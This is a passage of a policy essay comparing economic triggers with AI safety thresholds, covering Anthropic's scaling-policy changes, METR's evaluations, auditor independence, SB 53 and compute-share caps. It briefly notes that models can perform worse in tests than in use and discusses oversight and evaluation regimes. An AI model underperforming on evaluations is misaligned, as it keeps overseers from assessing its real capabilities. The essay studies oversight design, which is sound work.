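| 2.1 and 2.2, higher threshold | A model that could cause dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the combined growth in compute and efficiency |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
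| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, which now clearly refers to overall capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacement of the whole research staff, or a doubling over a baseline without significant help from AI |

Version 3.0 kept roughly the higher of the two earlier thresholds and dropped the lower one. Anthropic had committed to writing an "affirmative case" if a model crossed the lower threshold, identifying the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic no longer promises that document, but it recommends that the whole industry make a similar "strong argument" for safety, and its regular risk reports may include some of the analysis.

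The two thresholds could be far apart. Suppose entry-level work takes up 20 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI does all of it instantly. The project still needs the other 80 per cent, so it finishes 1.25 times as fast. This would cross the old lower threshold but fall well short of a doubling. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and AI that could replace junior staff would probably help senior staff too. Still, the response now starts at a much more advanced stage.

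On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The timing was awkward, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic did this to avoid crossing the threshold. The company had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so some of the response had begun without a trigger. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, came to think that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

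On the four criteria, the new threshold improves on the old one by testing for faster AI progress, which is closer to the danger than a model's ability to do a junior researcher's job. But a change of pace takes longer to establish than a single model's ability, and Anthropic's baseline covers at least three generations of models. The company can also act on a doubling it expects, but this saves time only if its forecasts are good.

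Statistical agencies can partly remedy this kind of change by publishing the old series alongside the new one for a while after they alter a definition. Readers can then see how much of any movement comes from the new definition. Anthropic could similarly have kept reporting whether each model met the junior-researcher test, so that outsiders would know whether and when the old rule would have fired. The current policy leaves room for something like this, since it says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding protections may be sensible.

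### Waiting for the outcome

All the AI measures discussed so far concern a model, its training or its likely effects. An outcome indicator measures what has already happened to people, such as how many have lost their jobs. EB and the Sahm rule both use outcome indicators, and some plans for AI-related job loss would do the same. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety as a state legislator, has proposed payments triggered by labour-market signals.

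Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger for its proposed government responses. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it, agencies measure it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. The first tier covers unemployment of about 5 per cent, when workers may be changing jobs faster than they can adapt. Its measures include training grants, wage insurance and investment accounts that give people a share in AI companies. At about 10 per cent, the second tier adds longer unemployment benefits, support for hard-hit industries and payments to people whose benefits have run out. Anthropic would also support rules at this level to slow job displacement, provided they applied to every firm. A further tier covers the possibility that the link between work and income breaks down.

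An outcome trigger doesn't require anyone to predict how a capability will affect the world. A model may be able to do an accountant's work for years before firms reorganise around it, or clients may insist on a human accountant. Several models that each look harmless in tests may together put many people out of work. Capability tests can't predict the effect on employment because it depends on prices, laws, habits and how many firms adopt the technology, but the unemployment rate reflects all of these factors.

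For the same reason, the unemployment rate moves late. A company has to train and release a model, firms have to adopt it, and workers have to lose their jobs and fail to find others before the rate rises. Publication and payment add further delays, and the choice of threshold can add a much longer one. Suppose unemployment starts at 5 per cent and climbs by 0.2 points a month. The Sahm rule would trigger in the fourth month, but the rate would take 25 months to reach 10 per cent. Since the Second World War, US unemployment has reached 10 per cent only in the early 1980s, in October 2009 and in spring and summer 2020.

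A trigger set at 10 per cent would rarely give a false alarm, but many families would have run out of money before it fired. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It puts the investment accounts in the first tier because they need years to grow and so must start before any disruption is visible. It also notes that the current triggers for extended unemployment benefits can fire late and unevenly, and wants Congress to consider making these benefits automatic and uniform across states.

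The unemployment rate can also miss the damage, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed. If four more lose their jobs and keep looking, unemployment rises to 9 per cent. If they stop looking instead, the labour force shrinks to 96 and the rate is only 5.2 per cent, although just as many people are out of work. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. People may also keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

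A broad indicator is an advantage in a recession trigger but may be a drawback here. Anthropic cites evidence that employment growth has already weakened for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A national rate would barely reflect this, so a narrower indicator, such as hiring of new graduates in exposed occupations, would probably give earlier warning. However, it would also be noisier, and firms may hire fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI.

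Policymakers also can't tell the cause of unemployment from the rate alone. Ten per cent unemployment could come from AI, a banking crisis or both. The cause may not matter much for income support, since people need money however they lost their jobs. It matters more for a rule that slows AI adoption, which would make little sense as a response to a banking crisis. Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour, and warns that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse. The two could look the same in the unemployment figures for months.

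Help with job loss is still useful after a delay, because a government can pay people afterwards and training can start a year late. But an outcome trigger is no use against an irreversible catastrophe. AI Futures makes this argument for forward-looking risk assessment, since a single failure may be unacceptable. Smaller incidents are also outcomes and can serve as warnings. The breach at Hugging Face led OpenAI to strengthen its controls before anything worse happened. However, a developer can't count on the first serious failure being small.

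## What happens when the party bound by a trigger also produces the measurement?

A state government can't choose its unemployment rate to avoid paying Extended Benefits. The rate depends on what thousands of employers do, and a governor who wanted to lower it would mostly have to get people into work. An AI developer has much more control over the measurement that would bind it. It builds the model, picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, interprets the scores and announces whether the model has crossed the developer's own threshold. It can get a convenient answer without lying, by stopping its tests early or by choosing the more favorable reading of an ambiguous result.

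Some economic rules have the same weakness, because the government that a rule binds also compiles the figures. The best-known failure is Greece's.

### Greece's deficit figures

Members of the European Union promise to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. A higher deficit can trigger the excessive deficit procedure, in which the other governments set a deadline for correcting it and can eventually fine a country that uses the euro. Each government reports its own deficit to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

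Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a 1999 deficit well under the limit for entry. Eurostat re-examined the accounts with a new Greek government in 2004, and again after another change of government in 2009.

| Year | Deficit as first reported or planned, % of GDP | Deficit after Eurostat's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
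| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 2006 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 2009 | 3.7 (planned) | 15.4 |

Greece reported a deficit below 3 per cent of GDP for every year from 1999 to 2003, but the revised figures were all above that limit. EU governments opened a deficit procedure against Greece only in 2004. They closed it in 2007 because Greece reported a deficit below the limit for 2006, and that figure was wrong too. The incorrect figures first kept the trigger from firing and later met the condition for ending the procedure.

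Only part of the difference was invented. Greece had left out military spending and overstated the surplus of its social security funds, but accountants could reasonably disagree about when to record the purchase of a weapon. The 3.7 per cent figure for 2009 was a plan, and Greece would have missed it anyway because of the recession. But the European Commission's report of January 2010 also found deliberate misreporting and political pressure on the statisticians. A government that settles its own arguable accounting questions is likely to settle most of them in its own favour.

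After the first revision, the Commission asked for the power to audit national accounts, but member governments refused. They agreed in July 2010, after the second revision had helped set off a debt crisis. Eurostat staff can now inspect the underlying accounts of central government, local government and social security funds if Eurostat sees a significant risk that a country's figures are wrong. Since 2011 the EU has also been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, whether deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over health spending in Valencia, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg.

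These powers don't protect the person who does the measuring. Andreas Georgiou, who took over the Greek statistical agency in 2010, produced the 15.4 per cent figure, and Eurostat accepted it. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years over accusations that he had inflated the deficit. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without the agency board's approval.

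### The dismissal of a statistics commissioner

In the United States, a separate agency produces the unemployment rate, but the president can dismiss its head. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said she had rigged the figures to make him and the Republicans look bad, but he offered no evidence.

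The ordinary explanation for large revisions is that many employers answer the monthly survey late, so the first estimate is based on incomplete replies. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and pointed out that the commissioner doesn't see the figures until staff have finished them.

The Bureau showed its independence after the dismissal by continuing to publish unwelcome figures. In September it lowered its June estimate again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs, and announced a preliminary estimate that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the Bureau had reported. But the dismissal may matter more later, when a future commissioner has to decide whether to defend an unwelcome change of method, a decision that people outside the agency would probably not notice.

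McEntarfer had a four-year term and Senate confirmation. The head of testing at an AI company usually has neither, and works for the firm whose product the test might delay. Such people have less protection than she had, though this doesn't mean that they skew their results.

### Prices that officials watch

Governments sometimes watch a market price instead of official figures, on the theory that thousands of traders are hard to pressure. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott showed why this can fail even if every trader is honest and well informed. When traders expect officials to act on a price, the price also reflects the expected action, so it reveals less about the underlying problem.

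Suppose a bank's shares would be worth V if its supervisor left it alone. The supervisor wants to rescue any bank with V below 50, and a rescue adds 20 to the value of the shares. Traders know all this, so the price P should be

P = V + 20 if V < 50, and P = V otherwise.

A weak bank with V = 40 and a sound bank with V = 60 then both trade at 60, so a supervisor who sees that price can't tell which bank it is. No rule based on the price alone can work here, because rescuing every bank priced at 60 makes the sound one worth 80, and rescuing none leaves the weak one worth 40.

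The supervisor can resolve this ambiguity with some independent information. An estimate of V that is always within 9 points of the truth would let the supervisor distinguish 40 from 60 and then infer the exact value from the price. Bond and colleagues therefore treat market prices as a complement to a supervisor's own knowledge, not a replacement for it.

The same problem would probably affect a rule that slowed AI development whenever a prediction market's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe rose above some level. If traders trusted the rule to work, the estimate would stay low partly because they expected the slowdown, so a low estimate would no longer be good evidence that developers could safely carry on. A government using such a rule would still need its own staff to examine the models.

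### The incentive not to declare

AI companies have a more direct reason to distort a measurement. Under the early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reaching a higher threshold meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0 was that these consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, which could mislead people about the risk. Companies rarely admit this about their own rules, but the argument also suited Anthropic because it supported making the rule less demanding.

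The argument can be put as a small inequality. Let K be what a declaration would cost the company in safeguards and delay. If the company stays silent, let d be the chance that someone finds out, and L the loss it would then suffer. A company acting only on self-interest declares when

dL > K.

If safeguards would cost $100 million and exposure would cost $400 million, a company weighing only those costs declares only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. A company that cares about safety for its own sake will declare at a lower chance of exposure, but it still has a financial incentive not to declare when exposure is unlikely. For Greece, the cost of declaring (K) included its place in the euro, while the chance of exposure (d) and the loss from it (L) were both small for years.

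Anthropic's rewrite, which also dropped its commitment to pause, lowered K, the burden that a declaration places on the company. This should make declarations more honest, but it also means that a declaration triggers less action. Outside evaluators can instead raise d, the chance that a false report is detected, and penalties can raise L, what the company loses if it is caught, without weakening the safeguards.

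The threshold for automated AI research was an early test. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which reviewed the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

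In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its own findings on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

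This sequence fits the idea that companies make more honest declarations when the consequences are milder. But Anthropic's models had also been given three more months to improve, METR's estimate was public by then, and investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. We can't tell from a single declaration which of these explanations is right.

Even a company that wants an accurate result may not get one, because models can perform worse in tests than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this possibility.

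### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

Developers and governments have tried several ways of involving an outside party. These arrangements differ in who pays, who sees the evidence and who makes the final decision.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who has access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review of Anthropic's risk reports | METR, mostly from donations | Reviewers read the private report, sometimes with other internal data | METR reaches its own conclusions; Anthropic rules on the threshold |
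| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR staff inside the company | As above, and Anthropic can redact what METR publishes |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Presumably the developer that hires them | The auditor, on terms agreed with the developer | The developer, with a committee of its board overseeing |
| California's SB 53 | Developers pay for their own assessments, and the state for enforcement | The public sees the framework; a state office receives risk summaries | The developer measures; the attorney general can go to court |

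Reviews of written reports have already found faults. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report, which had put the risk from automated research at "very low". METR agreed with the conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly broad questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it also had evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

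The terms of these reviews have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review but didn't, and it made no redactions. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the missing material.

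But Anthropic doesn't have to invite most of this scrutiny. Its policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic judges whether a case qualifies. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

Embedded evaluators see much more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to an assessment inside Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse data. It saw training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not ask for or receive access to try those models itself, and Anthropic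 could refuse individual requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

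Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The internal scores of unreleased models, which outsiders could not have known from product launches, make that argument hard to maintain.

Outsiders can also check whether the estimate makes sense. Cotra reasons that if better software has doubled overall progress while computing power has grown as before, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of software improvement is proportional to the square root of each, labour would have to be 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²) as productive with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to about 10, because each improvement is harder to find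 than the last. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12. The two figures are close, but the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the polls very little weight.

However, readers can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible and, if true, is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

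Eurostat is a public authority, so it can reject a country's figures while keeping the underlying accounts confidential. METR can only publish what it is allowed to and hope that people trust it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then read the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it, unless someone leaked it.

METR was still working on this assessment when Anthropic announced a broader programme of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators should own no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives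 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR has its own money, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes a finding could choose not to invite it back. Better access also won't settle every question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models.

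### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to which all of them report. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

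The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The auditors also have little to audit against yet, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap. The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls as its assessor, agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and publish a favourable report. The gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

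A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much these details matter. Factories there had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan moved a random group of factories to a system that assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

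The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that payment alone was to blame. Pollution is much easier to measure again than an AI model's abilities. But the accord resembles Gujarat's old system, since each company chooses its own auditor. The signatories could copy most of the new system by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because nobody has a good repeatable test for many dangerous abilities. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that such tests matter alongside access.

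### Verification under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty raises L in the inequality, though not by much for a company that spends billions on training. The law also protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that reported 1.97 as "not yet 2" would probably avoid the penalty.

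*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 trusts developers to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their models, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But verification is still weak. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Officials can check a company's risk summary for contradictions, but they can't tell whether the company tested the model properly unless they have the staff and access to repeat the test.

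Amodei wants legislation to go further and require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A legal duty would stop a company from withdrawing evaluators' access after a bad result, and no present arrangement does that.

Employees may be the easiest check to use in the meantime. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance and gives them an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger to the authorities. These employees already have access to the evidence and understand it, although many own shares whose value could fall if they speak up.

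## Should the whole response begin at a single line?

Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up came out just below two. The small shortfall mattered because the company had tied its duties to a doubling. If those duties had grown steadily with the speed-up, people would have had little reason to argue about a few hundredths. A rule with one line and one fixed response creates a cliff effect, in which a tiny change in the indicator causes a large change in what people receive or have to do.

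### When Extended Benefits end

Extended Benefits (EB) starts and stops all at once. In a state that uses the total-rate option, a worker who has used up regular benefits gets nothing more if average unemployment is 6.4 per cent, but gets 13 more weeks if it is 6.5 per cent and has risen enough. At $350 a week, the difference is worth $4,550 to the worker, and a state's unemployment estimate can easily be wrong by more than a tenth of a point.

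Ending benefits all at once is harsher than starting them all at once because it takes away money people already live on. Once a state fails all its tests and the 13-week minimum has passed, Extended Benefits (EB) stop for everyone about three weeks later. Someone who has drawn four of their 13 weeks loses the other nine.

The look-back can end a state's extended benefits (EB) all at once while jobs are still scarce. According to Brookings' *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes*, EB ended in most states in 2012, when unemployment was still high but had stopped rising. California's last payments were for the week ending 12 May 2012, when about 11 per cent of its labour force was unemployed. More than 90,000 people lost their remaining weeks of benefits. If each had been receiving $300 a week, the state's economy lost $27 million a week at once.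 The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for longer benefits, estimated that close to half a million Americans would lose long-term benefits earlier than expected in the first half of that year.

In August 2020, Brookings feared the same thing would happen in spring 2021, with national unemployment still above 8.5 per cent. Unemployment had fallen to about 6 per cent by then, so the forecast was too pessimistic, but the flaw Brookings identified is still in the law.

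### Staying just below the line

A cliff also changes the behaviour of anyone who can influence the indicator. French firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow stricter rules on redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

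Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on its whole wage bill. For a firm with 49 equally paid workers, hiring one more therefore costs that person's wage plus 2.3 per cent of 50 wages, or another 1.15 wages, which is more than twice the cost of the forty-ninth worker. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, but at only 0.9 per cent if wages could fall freely, so the total depends heavily on their model of the labour market, although the bulge itself does not.

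Some of it may be due to misreporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared different official records and found that some firms had underreported their number of employees. A regulator who saw 49 workers on a firm's tax return would not know whether the firm had stopped hiring or was employing more people than it reported.

### Slopes, tiers and separate off-lines

Designers can soften a cliff in three main ways. A slope makes the response grow with the indicator. Tiers divide one big step into several smaller ones. A separate shut-off line keeps the response going until the indicator is well below the level that started it. The table applies these designs to extra weeks of unemployment benefits in an invented state. The single line gives 26 weeks once unemployment reaches 6.5 per cent. The tiers give 13 weeks at 5.5 per cent and 13 more for each further full point.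 The slope gives 13 weeks per point above 5.5 per cent, counting fractions of a point. The design with a separate shut-off line gives 26 weeks from 6.5 per cent until the rate drops below 5.5 per cent.

| Quarter | Unemployment | Single line | Tiers | Slope | Separate off-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 0 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 26 | 26 | 14 | 26 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 26 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
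| 4 | 6.4% | 0 | 13 | 12 | 26 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 26 | 26 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 0 | 13 | 12 | 26 |
| 7 | 5.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unemployment barely changes from quarter 4 to quarter 6, but the single line turns the whole programme on and off again. Under the tiers, benefits double and then halve. Under the slope, they change by about two weeks, and with a separate off-line they don't change.

Bank regulators use a slope. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors, published a guide for making banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Its indicator is the credit gap g, the number of percentage points by which the ratio of private credit to GDP exceeds its long-run trend. The guide suggests no extra capital while g is below 2, and the maximum of 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets once g reaches 10. In between, the extra capital b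 is

b = 2.5 × (g − 2) ÷ 8.

With a gap of 6, b is 2.5 × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25 per cent. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital. An error of half a point in the gap would change that requirement by about $0.3 billion. If the guide had a single step at 6 instead, the same error could change the requirement from nothing to $5 billion, or the reverse.

The household payments that Dynan and Elmendorf simulated also follow a slope, since they equal the rise in the unemployment rate times GDP, but they start and stop abruptly. They start only after unemployment has risen by half a point, so the first payment is worth at least half a per cent of GDP a year. They stop once the rate drops below 5 per cent, however far it remains above its pre-recession base. For the COVID recession, that base was 3.6 per cent, the rate in December 2019, so payments would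 have been running at about 1.4 per cent of GDP a year just before they stopped. That is roughly $420 billion a year in an economy the size of 2025's. Dynan and Elmendorf chose a fixed cutoff of 5 per cent because unemployment might never return to a base set in an overheated economy.

A sloped response avoids both cliffs if it starts from zero at the line. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* describes such a plan for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A state's threshold would be one point above the 25th percentile of its unemployment rates over the previous 15 years, and its extra federal money would depend on how far its current rate was above that threshold. A state whose 25th percentile was 4.5 per cent would have a threshold of 5.5 per cent. It would get almost no extra money at 5.6 per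 cent unemployment and about 20 times as much at 7.5 per cent.

Slopes are the hardest of the three to explain to the people they affect, because a family can remember "26 more weeks" but not a number that changes every quarter. A slope can start early because its first payments are small, but it takes longer to reach full strength.

Tiers are easier to announce, and a low first tier lets help start early, but each boundary still creates a smaller cliff. A 2020 bill described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth would have put states into six tiers, so a state could have crossed five boundaries between the top tier and the bottom. Emergency benefits during the Great Recession also depended on state unemployment rates, and Congdon and Vroman report that the maximum number of weeks changed often enough to make the programme hard for states to run.

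A separate off-line is simple to state and gives people more certainty, but it makes the programme slower to stop. In the table, the state keeps paying 26 weeks at 6.4 per cent unemployment, while a neighbour that had never reached 6.5 would pay nothing at the same rate. When Feldstein proposed his payroll trigger in 2007, he suggested ending the stimulus either when employment began to rise or when it regained its earlier level. The second option could have kept the stimulus going for years longer. EB's minimum of 13 weeks on and 13 weeks off also keeps the programme from switching on and off repeatedly, but it can delay the programme's return.

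### Steps in AI commitments

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are tiers with large gaps between them. In May 2025 the company released two models on the same day, Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Doubt about Opus 4 was enough for Anthropic to apply the full set of ASL-3 safeguards.

A company could adjust some safeguards gradually instead of starting them all at one threshold. It can monitor a tenth of its conversations or all of them, or give a risky biology feature first to vetted laboratories and later to everyone. Protection against theft is harder to adjust gradually, because a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. Securing half of the possible ways in doesn't halve the risk if the thief can try them all.

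A pause is the largest step, and ending it brings another abrupt change, because researchers usually keep improving their methods while training is stopped. If they improve them at a rate that would triple training efficiency in a year, the first run after a six-month pause gets about 1.7 times as much out of the same computing power. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers "pacing", or adjusting the speed of development to how well society can cope.

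Compute thresholds are cliffs as well. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations brings duties that one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ normally doesn't. Developers could respond as French firms did, by stopping just short of the line, but there is no good evidence on whether models cluster there. Clustering is much easier to study among French firms because they have reliable head counts. Many AI developers don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would make any cluster below the line harder to see.

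The leading companies probably aren't clustering at these lines, because their models are far above them. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, puts today's frontier at about 10²⁷ operations. A company at that level would have to cut its compute by 99 per cent to get under the European line.

Smaller developers have more reason to care. Sacks says that Anthropic has circulated a sample bill in Congress that also uses 10²⁵ and counts all training to date, including later fine-tuning. He objects that a start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model of that size would take on audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports that only a large laboratory can afford. This is an opponent's reading of a draft, but any cumulative threshold has this problem, because a company that adds 1 per cent to someone else's training could take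 on all the duties.

### Shares of compute

AI Futures has proposed a response that a government could tighten or loosen. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on outside customers, perhaps 70 per cent, and another share on safety research that they publish, perhaps 25 per cent. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. The government would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. Raising the customers' share to 100 per cent would amount to a pause, which would make a pause one end of a scale instead of a separate decision.

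The publication requirement avoids an argument about which research counts as safety research. A company that used the 25 per cent to improve its products would use its own resources and then have to share the results with its competitors. AI Futures would start this share at about 5 per cent, see whether it produced useful safety work, and then raise it. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since they could otherwise have nominal customers do their research for them.

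In November, Larsen and Dean reduced this to a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does most AI research) by about a year. The proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts this research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and uses 51 per cent to serve customers.

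A cap like this could follow a slope. Suppose a company doing research at the normal pace may use 60 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities, and one that has doubled its pace may use only 15 per cent. If s is the company's pace as a multiple of normal, the cap between those points is

cap = 60 − 45 × (s − 1).

These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of a slope. At s = 1.5 the cap is 37.5 per cent. At 1.97, which METR calculated from one of its indicators for Anthropic, the cap is 16.35 per cent, compared with 15 per cent at exactly 2. The company would gain little by arguing that s was just under 2.

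However, a slope gives more companies a reason to understate their figures. With a single line, only a company near it gains from doing so. Under this formula, reporting 1.3 instead of 1.5 would gain a company another 9 per cent of its compute, and the same would be true anywhere between normal and double speed. The regulator would also need an accurate number all the time, whereas with a single line it only needs to know which side a company is on. METR's own range for Anthropic was wide enough to include both 1.3 and 3.

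Audits of the shares are also imprecise. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company capped at 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent.

Another weakness, which AI Futures acknowledges, is that a fixed share gains most of its extra time early, while models are less capable. Time is most valuable later, when the risks are higher and AI can do more of the safety research. A government could tighten the cap as models improve, if it kept measuring them well.

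### Waiting periods

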